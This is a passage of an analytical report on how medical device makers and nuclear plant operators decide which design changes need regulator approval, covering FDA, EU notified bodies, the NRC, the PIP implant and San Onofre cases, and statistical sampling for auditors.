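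The recall does not show that an unfiled change hurt anyone. Some of the faults may have been present in versions the FDA had cleared, and an earlier review might not have found the others. The missing submissions probably made the faults slower to fix, because BD had to bring the whole system up to date with the FDA instead of submitting only the corrections. Reviewers also had to assess years of changes together, a difficulty the working group had described in 2010.

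In December 2024, BD agreed to pay $175 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The commission found that BD had misled investors about the regulatory risks of continuing to sell the pump, and had overstated its income by not recording the cost of fixing software flaws. The penalty was for what BD had told investors, not for selling pumps without clearance, but it still gives finance departments a reason to check what is in their companies' letters to file.

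### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that expects to keep changing a device can now ask the FDA to approve some of the changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a specific legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's draft guidance *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) describes a plan as documentation of the changes a company will make and how it will assess them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it clears both, the company can make the planned changes without a new 510(k), as long as it follows the plan.

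The plans resemble a proposal that industry made during the dispute over the threshold. In 2013 the FDA asked for comments on letting companies agree "critical specifications" with the agency as part of a 510(k). For example, an implant maker that expected to change suppliers might agree with the FDA that any new material must have a tensile strength of 950 megapascals, give or take 15, measured in a particular way. It could then switch without a new 510(k) to any material that met this and any other critical specifications.

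Fixed limits also prevent small changes from adding up, because the strength could never fall below 935 megapascals however many times the company changed suppliers. But a property that nobody had thought to specify could still get worse with each new material. The FDA also expected reviewers to need extra time to agree on the specifications, and asked what should happen if the device was ready for clearance before they had finished.

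Plans are particularly useful for software based on AI, because a company may want to retrain it repeatedly on new data, and each round of retraining can alter its performance. The FDA's current guidance on plans for such software dates from August 2025, according to the agency's list of *Devices Guidances*. The FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make
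- a protocol for managing data, retraining the software, testing its performance and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The protocol would specify where the test images must come from, require that they be kept separate from the training images, and set the minimum share of collapsed lungs that the new version must detect. If the new version missed that minimum, the company could not release it under the plan. Flagging pneumonia as well would be a new use, so the company would need to go back to the FDA.

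The company still decides whether an update fits its plan, so it can still under-classify a change. For example, it could describe retraining on a new kind of scanner as routine when the plan covers only the old kind. But an investigator can more easily check whether a test result meets an agreed minimum than whether an engineer was right to call a new risk insignificant. A company also generally needs the FDA's agreement to change the plan, so it can't lower the minimum on its own after a version has failed.

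If a company later uses the device as a predicate for a new product, the 2022 law also requires the FDA to compare that product with the version of the device originally cleared, without the changes made under the plan.

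## Taking a device change to a notified body in the European Union

A manufacturer that sells medical devices in the European Union usually has to take important changes to a notified body, typically a private certification company. Under the Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, a notified body must assess nearly every device above the lowest risk class before the manufacturer can sell it. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), there are 51 notified bodies under the MDR.

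The test for a change depends on which certificate the device has. For a device with an MDR certificate, the manufacturer checks whether the change needs the notified body's prior approval. For an older device sold under transitional rules, the manufacturer must also check whether it is a significant change in design or intended purpose, because such a change ends the device's right to use those rules.

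### Changing a device certified under the MDR

Under section 2.4 of Annex IX of the MDR, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about any plan for "substantial changes" to its quality management system (the procedures by which it designs, makes and monitors its devices) or to the range of devices the system covers. Under section 4.10, a change to the device itself needs the notified body's approval if it "could affect the safety and performance of the device" or the conditions prescribed for its use. The FDA's test includes the word "significantly" and this one doesn't, so as written, the European test covers more changes.

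Section 4.10 applies only to class III devices, which carry the highest risk, and to most implants in class IIb, the next class down. For other devices, a manufacturer's reporting duties depend largely on its contract with the notified body. Annex VII requires notified bodies to agree with manufacturers on how manufacturers will report changes to a device's design, intended use or claims, and on how to check whether a change is significant. Two companies with similar devices can therefore have different reporting duties.

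Suppose a company has a certificate for a coronary stent in lengths from 8 to 38 mm and wants to add a 48 mm version. Its regulatory staff first compare the new version with the certified range. A longer stent is harder to push through a curved artery and may be more likely to fracture, so the change could affect safety and the company must report it. The notified body then decides whether the new length needs a fresh conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. For a supplement, it reviews the company's evidence, such as fatigue tests and clinical data. The company can't sell the longer stent until the notified body approves it.

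If the company instead changes the ink on the outer carton, its staff will probably decide that the change can't affect safety, performance or conditions of use. They record the decision and go ahead. The notified body makes the final decision on the stent, but it sees the ink change only if an auditor later picks it from the company's records. The manufacturer's first screening therefore determines which changes reach the notified body, which then relies mostly on what the manufacturer submits.

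### Changing a device on sale under the old rules

Before the MDR, manufacturers certified devices under EU directives from the 1990s. Article 120 of the MDR lets them keep selling many of these "legacy devices" until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class. One condition is that the manufacturer has made no significant change to the design or intended purpose since 26 May 2021. To make such a change, it needs an MDR certificate for the altered device, which can take more than a year to get.

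The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) sets out the test in its *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), also known as MDCG 2020-3. The group consists of representatives of the member states, and a European Commission official chairs it. Its guidance isn't legally binding. The current revision has a main flowchart and five more detailed ones, labelled A to E.

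Suppose a company sells an infusion pump under an old certificate. It wants to replace the pump's lead-acid battery with a lithium iron phosphate one, which needs new software to estimate the remaining charge. The main flowchart exempts corrective actions that a national authority has accepted, but this change isn't one, so the company works through the charts:

- **Chart A, intended purpose.** The pump will treat the same patients in the same way, so the company moves on.
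- **Chart B, design.** A change to the control mechanism, operating principle, energy source or alarms is significant. The MDCG doesn't count this swap of battery chemistry as a change of energy source, though it would count a switch from battery to mains power. A shorter operating time would also be significant, but tests show that the new battery lasts at least as long.
- **Chart C, software.** The flowchart asks whether the change alters an algorithm, and the new charge estimate does. But the accompanying text treats an algorithm change as significant only if it may alter the diagnosis or therapy. The company relies on the text and explains why the estimate doesn't affect how the pump delivers a drug.
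- **Charts D and E, materials and sterilisation.** The battery doesn't touch the patient and the pump isn't sterile, so neither chart applies.

The change is therefore not significant. It would be significant if the new software also changed how the pump handles a low-battery alarm, because the MDCG lists the "handling of alarm situation" among significant changes.

Chart C is the weakest part of this reasoning because a company that followed the flowchart literally would reach the opposite answer from one that followed the text. The MDCG tells manufacturers to ask their notified body if they are in doubt, but a company that wants to keep selling its pump has an obvious incentive to decide that the answer is clear.

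The manufacturer has to justify and document its decision on whether a change is significant, and show it to a national authority on request, much as an American company does with a letter to file. In the EU, though, a notified body that issued the old certificate must also verify the change, either beforehand or during later surveillance. It may confirm in writing that a change isn't significant, but it can't amend the old certificate.

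The European test is more lenient than the FDA's towards some improvements. If a manufacturer redesigns a connector so that nurses are less likely to attach the wrong tube, the MDCG treats the change as non-significant as long as it doesn't worsen the balance of benefit and risk. In the United States, a change meant to make a device significantly safer needs a new 510(k). In Europe, though, the MDCG counts adding an alarm system as significant even if it makes the device safer, so a company might leave the old alarms in place until it gets an MDR certificate.

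The flowcharts also cover one change at a time and have no step for combining it with earlier ones. This matters less for dimensions, because the certified range sets a limit. A new stent length, for example, is significant only if it falls outside that range. Software has no comparable range, so a company could make a long series of small changes without any of them ending the transition.

### Checking what the manufacturer did not report

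Notified bodies audit manufacturers with MDR certificates at least once a year. An auditor can compare a company's internal list of changes with the changes it reported, and ask why any were left out. The notified body reviews the technical file for every class III device. For most devices in classes IIa and IIb, it reviews a sample of files before certification and more during surveillance, so years can pass before it reviews a particular device's file.

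The notified body must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test whether devices or samples from the production line match the technical file. This check is the most likely to find a change that the company deliberately kept out of its records.

The national authorities that supervise notified bodies must audit each one on site every year and review a sample of its assessments of technical files. A team that includes experts from the Commission and other member states takes part in a full reassessment every five years. These reviews can show whether a notified body handled a submission badly, but are much less likely to reveal a change that the manufacturer never submitted.

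Because the manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, the MDR has rules meant to limit the conflict of interest. Assessors' pay can't depend on the results of their assessments, and a lead auditor should generally not audit the same company for more than three years in a row. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. But the manufacturer can still apply first to the notified body with the most accommodating reputation. Experiments with auditors in other fields also suggest that who pays them affects what they report.

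### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a notified body involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Its breast implants were approved with medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually high numbers of ruptures. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

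The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between November 1998 and March 2008, always with advance notice, and did not examine the business records or have the implants tested. Mas told police that he had ordered staff to hide evidence of the unapproved silicone before the visits. Records of PIP's gel purchases might have exposed the fraud, because the company bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

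PIP concealed a departure from the approved design rather than misclassifying a change by mistake, and a better definition of "significant" would not have stopped it. The case is still a severe test of any system in which an outside reviewer bases its decisions on what the manufacturer submits.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the old directive gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because the lower courts had found no such evidence. In 2020 the German court accepted that a notified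 body could owe patients compensation for breaching its duties, and sent a health insurer's case back to a lower court.

French courts were stricter. In 2018 the Court of Cassation overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent. Courts in each country applied their own liability laws, so the rulings don't simply contradict each other, but they left notified bodies unsure how suspicious they were legally required to be.

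EU institutions tightened the rules before most of these judgments. In September 2013 the Commission introduced joint assessments of notified bodies and recommended that these bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least every three years. The MDR requires notified bodies to make these visits, though only every five years, and to test samples, even when they have no reason to suspect a problem.

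### Complaints of delay and cost

The stricter regime began with too few notified bodies. The European Commission acknowledges that this created bottlenecks and that many manufacturers were unprepared. Hospitals risked losing devices they relied on, so the EU extended the transitional periods. The Commission's later evaluation found that the assessment procedures were too complex, slow and costly, and that notified bodies and national authorities did not apply the law consistently enough.

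BVMed, an association of German device manufacturers, wants a limit on how long a notified body can wait before it starts assessing a substantial change, and a single combined limit of 90 days. Its members would benefit from faster approvals, but there is also a safety argument for the request, because a manufacturer's staff have more reason to decide that a change doesn't need approval if approval takes many months.

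In December 2025 the Commission drafted time limits for each stage of initial certification, changes and recertification. *Annex VII* (2025), from the notified bodies' association Team-NB, summarises them. The draft gave a notified body 30 days to assess a request for a change, according to slides from the notified body BSI (2026). Notified bodies can pause this period, so the actual wait could be longer. The Commission has since adopted the rules, and Pinsi, who heads BSI's notified body for medical devices, has encouraged clients to consider how the rules affect the timing of applications.

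### The proposal to revise the regulation

On 16 December 2025 the Commission also proposed a wider revision of the MDR, as part of a package that covers diagnostic tests too. It expects the package to save more than €3 billion a year.

The European Commission wants notified bodies to sort changes into three classes. A manufacturer could make the first kind without telling the notified body, would have to report the second but could proceed without approval, and could make the third only after approval. The manufacturer and the notified body could also agree on a predetermined change control plan, similar to those in the United States.

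The middle class of changes could make under-classification easier to find, because the notified body would receive a record of changes it had not approved and could question any that looked too important for that class. The FDA considered periodic lists of unsubmitted changes for much the same reason, but did not adopt them. The manufacturer would still classify each change initially, and the notified body would not learn of those in the lowest class until an audit.

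The Commission also wants fewer audits. The table compares its proposal with the current rules.

| Check | Current MDR | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance audits | At least once a year | Every two years where the absence of safety issues justifies it |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only "for-cause" |
| Technical files in classes IIa and IIb | Samples before certification and during surveillance | One representative device before certification, with no systematic review during surveillance |
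| Certificates | Valid for up to five years | No fixed expiry, with periodic reviews in proportion to risk |
| Supervision of notified bodies | Yearly audits by national authorities and a full reassessment every five years | Monitoring with a joint team at least every two years, and no full five-yearly reassessment |

The change to unannounced audits is the hardest to defend after PIP. A for-cause audit requires grounds for suspicion, and the German courts found that TÜV Rheinland had none during the years when PIP was deceiving it. Better injury reporting might now provide grounds sooner, but only after patients have received the device. The possibility of an inspection on any day also deters fraud, because a company would have to keep it hidden all year. This deterrence is missing from the argument for the Commission's approach, which is that a visit every five years rarely catches anyone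 and notified bodies could spend the time on companies with known problems.

TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, an open letter from July 2026, objected to nearly abolishing unannounced audits and reducing other checks. The association represents Germany's TÜV companies, which earn money from the audits. This self-interest doesn't weaken the point about PIP, a case that was very expensive for one of its members, TÜV Rheinland.

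As an alternative, TÜV-Verband and Team-NB (2026) suggest lighter checks for manufacturers with a good record. This would reward careful companies, but a company's record can also look good because nobody has found its faults. PIP, for example, kept its certification for more than a decade. The FAA's new method of deciding how closely to check ODA holders has the same flaw.

The evidence behind the proposal comes disproportionately from industry. Companies and business associations sent about 61 percent of the 427 responses to the Commission's call for evidence, while consumer organisations sent one. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered one unnecessary for targeted simplifications. In October 2024 the S&D Group, the centre-left bloc in the European Parliament, had called for a thorough impact assessment before any revision and opposed ending recertification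 without one. The Commission did publish an evaluation and an estimate of savings, but the estimate can't show how many unsafe changes the audits would have found.

Member states broadly supported the proposal, but several were wary of the combined effect of its simplifications, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June. Several also worried that lower fees for small manufacturers could endanger the finances of notified bodies, and questioned whether the Commission should set the fees. If the Commission set them, notified bodies could not compete on price, but manufacturers could still choose a lenient one.

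EU health ministers agreed the Council's negotiating position on 8 December 2026, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). TÜV-Verband welcomed some progress in the position the same day but warned that it still meant fewer independent checks. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved its own amendments, which largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In June, Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the vote would be in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text. Until it takes effect, manufacturers remain subject to yearly audits and unannounced visits.

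## Changing a nuclear plant without asking first

The company that operates a US nuclear power plant decides for itself whether a change to the plant needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so it can often make changes without asking. The rule that allows this, section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1962. As with a letter to file, the company classifies the change in its own name. But the nuclear rule contains written criteria for the decision and requires regular reports to the regulator. NRC inspectors also routinely check a sample of the changes that companies decided not to evaluate.

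### From screening to evaluation

Changes are judged against the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design, its operating limits and how it would withstand accidents. The licensee, the company that holds the operating licence, must keep this report up to date. Licensees classify changes using NRC-endorsed guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation.

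A licensee first checks whether section 50.59 applies. It doesn't apply to replacing a part with an identical one, which counts as maintenance, or to changes for which another regulation has more specific criteria. The licensee needs a licence amendment from the NRC for any change that would alter the technical specifications (the operating limits that form part of the licence), regardless of its effect on safety.

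The next step is screening. The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines a change as something that affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. If the licensee finds no adverse effect on any of these, it screens the change out and can go ahead. The guidance treats an effect as adverse if the licensee has to redo an analysis to show that equipment still meets its safety requirements.

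An adverse effect leads to a full written evaluation. The licensee must apply for a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report analyses
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analysed accident
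- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make possible a type of accident that the report does not analyse
- make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material
- depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes and that supports the plant's design or safety analyses.

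The phrase "more than a minimal increase" lets a licensee make the plant slightly less safe in some respect without approval. The NRC revised the rule in 1999 partly to give licensees this flexibility. For example, a licensee can install a replacement pump that is slightly less likely to start than the old one if it judges the difference minimal and the change meets none of the other criteria. The regulation contains no figure for "minimal", and one NRC inspector later said that it should contain one.

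These four criteria apply only to changes for the worse, whereas the FDA's threshold for devices also covers improvements. A nuclear licensee can therefore install a safer part without waiting for a reviewer, but it also has a reason to describe a new part as safer.

The baseline also moves, because it includes changes to the safety report that the licensee has made under section 50.59 since the last update. A series of minimal increases could therefore add up without any one of them crossing the threshold. The FDA avoids this by comparing each version of a device with the last one it cleared. The nuclear rule sets a fixed reference point only for the barriers, because a licensee can't alter their design limits without an amendment.

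### What the NRC gets to see

The licensee must keep a written explanation of why each evaluated change needed no amendment. It keeps the records for changes to the plant until the licence ends. It also sends the NRC a brief description of the changes, with a summary of each evaluation, at least every 24 months. The FDA twice considered asking device makers for similar lists but never required them.

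The list leaves out most decisions, however. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined how the agency had overseen one large replacement, at the San Onofre plant in California. It also reported that licensees carried out about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year, or about 49,000 nationwide. Licensees must report only the evaluations, about 1 percent of the total, so a change that a licensee wrongly screens out never appears on the list. The NRC holds that the rule doesn't even require a record of the screening, although the industry guidance tells licensees to keep one.

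Inspectors are therefore the main check on screening. They must routinely read a sample of these decisions, which FDA investigators don't have to do with letters to file. An inspection procedure from the NRC (2006) required NRC inspectors at a site with two reactors to review at least six evaluations and 12 changes that the licensee had decided not to evaluate. The NRC (2016) replaced these with a combined minimum of 18 and let inspectors choose how many would be changes without an evaluation. Under the NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025), in effect since July 2025, a team samples both kinds of decision every four years instead of every three, as part of a wider engineering inspection that takes about 420 hours per site. The NRC has also drawn up a procedure to carry over the requirements of this inspection and several older ones.

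If inspectors disagree with a licensee, they can keep the question open until it provides more information. They can also record a violation, which the NRC grades by its importance to safety, and the agency can extend the inspection. But inspectors usually arrive during or after the change. NRC staff reviewed 12 years of these inspections and counted 138 findings, all of low safety significance. The former head of the NRC's reactor office took this as a sign that the system worked, but the count can't show how many mistakes inspectors missed.

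### The steam generators at San Onofre

In 2004 Southern California Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build four steam generators for San Onofre, two for each of its working reactors. Hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes in each steam generator and boils the water outside them, making steam for the turbines. The tube walls also keep the reactor's radioactive water in.

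The new generators were the same height and diameter as the old ones, but each was about 24 tons heavier and had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. Mitsubishi also redesigned the bars that were supposed to stop the tubes vibrating. Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that it planned to replace the generators under section 50.59. Edison sought license amendments for related changes to the technical specifications, such as the criteria for repairing tubes, but concluded that the new design didn't need an amendment.

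After screening, Edison sent only three items to a full evaluation, all of them changes in how engineers had analysed the generators. Edison therefore marked the evaluation's seven criteria about physical effects "N/A" and answered "no" to the one about methods. The evaluation never covered whether the new design made a tube failure more likely, because Edison had already screened out the physical changes.

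NRC inspectors picked this decision for review in August 2009, shortly before installation began. The inspector who examined it had joined the agency straight from college and was on roughly his second inspection of this kind. He spent two or three days on the package, and the team reported no problems. Edison installed the generators in Unit 2 in 2010 and in Unit 3 in 2011.

On 31 January 2012, after Unit 3 had run for about 11 months with its new generators, a tube began to leak and operators shut the reactor down. The radiation dose to a member of the public was about 0.00005 millirem, compared with an annual limit of 100. But more than 100 tubes had worn significantly by rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. Unit 2, already shut down for refuelling, also had unexpected wear.

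The NRC (2012) blamed faulty computer modelling and manufacturing issues. The model had underestimated how severe the flow of steam and water would be, and the flow made the tubes vibrate until they touched. Edison proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power, but in June 2013 it announced that it would permanently close both reactors, which were licensed until 2022.

### Whether Edison needed approval

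The NRC sent a special inspection team to San Onofre in March 2012. In its first report, the team found that Edison had reviewed the major design changes as section 50.59 required, but it left open two questions about methods. One was about Edison's use of a different program, ABAQUS, to calculate stresses. Edison considered this a revision of its existing method, but the inspectors decided it was a new method, so Edison should have checked whether the NRC had approved it for that use.

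In November 2012 the NRC recorded a minor violation for the inadequate written explanation, but said the switch would not have needed an amendment because the agency had approved ABAQUS for "similar applications" elsewhere. The inspector general objected that the rule requires approval for the "intended application". The regional office replied that the NRC had accepted the program for piping calculations when it licensed another plant, Comanche Peak. The inspector who had closed the question conceded that his inspection plan was "probably flawed", because he hadn't looked for explicit approval of the same use.

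The inspector general found larger gaps in the screening, which omitted at least 14 changes of method in the updated safety report. Two NRC branch chiefs who read the package for the investigation also criticised unsupported statements, such as the claim that the new materials were a "vast improvement". One thought a proper review would need far more hours than the inspection allowed. The inspector general concluded that the NRC had missed an opportunity in 2009 and had no assurance that its original conclusion was correct.

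NRC officials gave the inspector general different answers about whether Edison had needed an amendment. The leader of the special team thought it hadn't, but said his team might have missed something. A former deputy head of the regional office thought Edison had breached the criterion on malfunctions, which Edison disputed. The acting head of the reactor office said he couldn't tell, because nobody knew whether Edison had assessed the missing items.

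In March 2015, senior NRC managers concluded in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) that the rule remained adequate even for replacing major components. They argued that section 50.59 determines who reviews a change, and that a licensee should verify the design before that step. The NRC had cited Edison for failing to verify its design. The managers promised clearer guidance and more training, but no extra inspection hours. They also said the special team had found Edison's conclusion consistent with the rule, a more definite account than several officials had given the inspector general.

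The managers were right that the disputed paperwork didn't cause the leak. The flow model did, but the criterion on methods didn't apply to it because the final safety analysis report (FSAR) didn't describe how engineers had modelled the flow in the original generators. An inspector on the special team explained that "if the methodology is not in the FSAR, they didn't depart from it". The less a baseline document contains, the fewer changes a licensee has to compare with it. Dapas and colleagues acknowledged that the FSAR had little detail on the generators, partly because vendors generally treat their design criteria as proprietary.

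Some members of the public suspected that Edison had designed the generators to avoid an NRC review. The managers saw nothing wrong with designing a change to fit section 50.59, and the industry guidance explicitly lets licensees redesign a change so that it needs no approval. This is reasonable if the criteria cover the important risks, but at San Onofre the criteria did not lead anyone to question the flow model.

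### Would an NRC review have found the fault?

The inspector general also asked officials whether a licence amendment review would have caught the problem. The former head of the regional office thought it would have prompted the right questions. Edison had accepted a void fraction (the share of steam in the steam-water mixture) of up to 95 percent. He said that no other plant went above 90 percent and that a reviewer would have asked why Edison's was higher. He added that the NRC would not have approved the generators "as designed".

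The acting head of the reactor office disagreed, and the region's deputy head at the time of the investigation doubted that reviewers would have found the error. He said that if a licensee explains its model and reports the result, the NRC may simply accept it.

The void fraction is the best evidence that a review could have helped, because a reviewer could have noticed an unusual limit without knowing that the model was wrong. The claim that the NRC would have rejected the design is weaker because it relies on what everyone learned after the leak. A review would probably have had a better chance of catching the problem than a three-day inspection, but it might well have ended with Edison giving a plausible answer based on the same faulty model.

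An amendment would also have given people public notice of the project and a chance to request a hearing. The environmental group Friends of the Earth petitioned the NRC in June 2012 to make Edison apply for one, but by then the generators were damaged.

The opposing argument is that licensees had used section 50.59 for most such projects without similar trouble. Of 65 US plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under the rule since 1989, and six had obtained an amendment first. Requiring an amendment every time would have given reviewers a lot more work to catch one known failure, which caused almost no radiation exposure. The main loss was financial. Edison had expected the replacement project to cost about $680 million, and NRC officials said it wasn't their job to protect a licensee from a bad investment.

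### Reports that went unread

NRC staff made little use of the lists that licensees sent them. Under agency procedures, project managers were to review each update of a safety report within 90 days and consider the licensee's section 50.59 report at the same time. The inspector general looked at 21 recent updates and found that project managers had reviewed five on time and taken more than a year to review nine others. Only two of the 21 reviews mentioned the section 50.59 reports.

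The NRC had documented two reviews for San Onofre in ten years, although Edison had submitted six updates. Neither review mentioned changes under section 50.59. One project manager thought another group at headquarters read those reports, and another thought regional inspectors used them. The NRC set up a working group to write better instructions, but instructions were not the only problem, since both managers said the reviews were a low priority.

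This weakens the case for periodic lists of device changes but doesn't refute it. Even if nobody reads a list when it is filed, it can help investigators after an accident, and writing it makes the licensee summarise its reasoning for an outsider.

### Proposed changes in 2026

In July 2026 the NRC proposed two changes to section 50.59 as part of a 550-page overhaul of reactor rules, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Licensees could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase. They could also adopt some new methods of analysis without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for verifying and validating the methods and handling uncertainty. The public comment period closed on 31 August.

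Numerical estimates would make "minimal" less subjective, but they would be only as reliable as the models used to produce them. The proposal on methods would relax the criterion at issue in the ABAQUS dispute. That could be a good trade, because NRC approval of ABAQUS would not have prevented the tubes from wearing out, whereas properly validating the flow model might have. But the licensee would run the validation programme, so the NRC would need inspectors who could tell whether it was thorough.

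The NRC is also revising the guidance licensees use when they apply section 50.59 to digital upgrades. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reported in November that the draft would remove wording that seemed to rule out digital changes to the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. If the NRC adopts the draft, licensees may classify more changes to their most safety-critical control equipment themselves. They would then have to judge whether a change made a software malfunction more than minimally more likely, which is as hard for them as it is for device makers.

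## Auditing classifications after the fact

Much of the evidence that a company misclassified a change is in the company's own files, so someone has to read them. The auditor may be a government inspector, an assessor from a notified body or an employee from another department, but the work is similar. Suppose an auditor is checking an infusion pump maker that has classified 300 changes as minor over three years, meaning it decided they needed no outside review.

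### Getting a complete list

The auditor starts by asking for a list of every change since the last approval, with its date, its class and the name of the person who classified it. Companies can easily leave out supplier substitutions, software patches, new factory settings and reworded instructions, because their staff may not think of these as design changes. The list should also show any reclassified changes, and those downgraded from major to minor deserve a closer look.

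The auditor then compares the list with records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as drawing revisions, purchase orders, software version history and release notes. The FDA requires device makers to review, approve and document design and production changes whether or not they need a new 510(k), so even a change without a letter to file should have left an engineering record. The auditor should start from those records and look for each change on the list, because starting from the list can't reveal what is missing from it. Another good test is to compare a pump from the warehouse with the version the FDA last cleared and ask for the paperwork behind each difference.

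No sample can find a change that isn't on the list, such as PIP's undeclared switch to industrial silicone in its breast implants.

### How many files to read

Few auditors have time to read 300 files. If a company has called N changes minor, K of them wrongly, and the auditor picks n at random, the probability that the sample includes at least one wrong decision is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

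where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The part after the minus sign is the probability that every file in the sample is one of the correct ones. For a small sample, 1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ gives nearly the same answer.

Suppose that 6 of the pump maker's 300 decisions are wrong. The table shows the chance that a random sample includes at least one of them, and the chance that the auditor notices one if they recognise only half of the wrong decisions in the sample.

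| Files read | Sample includes a wrong decision | Auditor notices one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27 percent | 14 percent |
| 60 | 74 percent | 47 percent |
| 117 | 95 percent | 73 percent |

The smallest sample is close to the NRC's 2016 minimum of 18 files. The last column matters because auditors sometimes miss errors, as NRC inspectors did at San Onofre.

A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 13 of the 300 decisions were wrong, a random sample of 60 would still miss all 13 about 5 percent of the time.

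At a town hall for industry in April, an FDA official said that investigators no longer use a statistical sampling plan and instead choose records based on the product's risks and their own experience (FDA, 2026). This is sensible if the aim is to find dangerous errors quickly, since a change to an alarm is more likely to hurt someone than a change to a carton. But hand-picked files can't show how often a company misclassifies changes, and a company that can guess which files will interest an investigator may take more care with those. An auditor with time for 60 files could choose 20 by risk and draw the other 40 at random.

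### Redoing the decision

For each file, the auditor should classify the change from its description and the evidence before looking at the company's conclusion. For the pump, that means working through the FDA's flowcharts again, with the last cleared version as the baseline. The auditor should apply the rules in force and the facts available at the time of the original decision. If later complaints undermined that decision, the auditor should check whether the company reopened it.

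Some files won't contain enough information to support any classification. The auditor should count these separately, because a missing explanation may hide an error or only mean that someone was in a hurry. Other decisions will be close calls. If a second auditor classifies the same files without seeing the first one's answers, the two can see how often competent people disagree, and avoid treating every disagreement with the company as a violation.

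An auditor who reads files one at a time won't spot a project that the company split into smaller changes. To find one, the auditor needs the whole list of changes, sorted by component or function instead of by date. Changes that share a project number, a budget or a release date may belong together, as may changes that would have been pointless on their own. The auditor should also add up the changes to anything measurable. Suppose five changes each cut the pump's battery runtime by ten minutes. The company might reasonably judge each cut insignificant, but the pump now runs for 50 minutes less than the one the FDA cleared.

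### Interviewing the classifier and acting on errors

After reading the file, the auditor should interview the person who classified the change, without a manager in the room. Useful questions include what would have made the change major, who was waiting for the classification, and whether it changed after someone objected. People often give tidier reasons two years later than they had at the time, so the auditor should check any explanation that isn't in the file against other records. Comparing classifiers can also help. If one engineer calls 2 percent of changes major and a colleague doing similar work calls 15 percent major, the auditor should find out why.

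If a decision was wrong, the most urgent task is to find out whether the change has put anyone at risk, and shipments may have to stop. The company must then get the review it skipped or return to the approved design. The auditor should also look for the same mistake in other files by the same engineer or from the same project. One wrong decision in a random sample of 60 suggests about five among the 300, although the true number could easily be two or ten. An auditor who treats each error as a one-off, as FAA inspectors usually did at Boeing's 737 factory, is unlikely to find the rest.

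### How large a penalty would have to be

Audits can also deter companies from under-classifying changes on purpose. Suppose the pump maker saves $10 million in total by avoiding review of the six changes, and faces a single penalty if the auditor finds any of them. The company gains on average unless the penalty exceeds $10 million divided by the probability of detection. If the auditor recognises every wrong decision in the files it reads, the penalty must exceed about $37.5 million when it reads 15 files, or about $13.5 million when it reads 60. The penalty includes whatever the company loses by having to go through review after all.

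A company that breaks the rules only once is harder to deter. If one of the 300 decisions is wrong, a sample of 15 has a 5 percent chance of including it, so the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to offset the same $10 million gain. A sample of 60 raises the chance to 20 percent, but the penalty would still have to exceed $50 million. Boeing's settlement with the FAA over its South Carolina plant was $1.21 million, far smaller than either figure.

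This calculation leaves out honest error. An engineer who believes a change is minor isn't weighing a fine against a gain, so a larger fine will help only if it makes the company check its work more carefully. The calculation also leaves out factors that would let a smaller fine work. A company may lose customers if its conduct becomes public, its managers may face personal liability, and an injury or a whistleblower may expose the error without an audit. Regulators shouldn't rely on such exposure, though, because it often comes after someone has been hurt.

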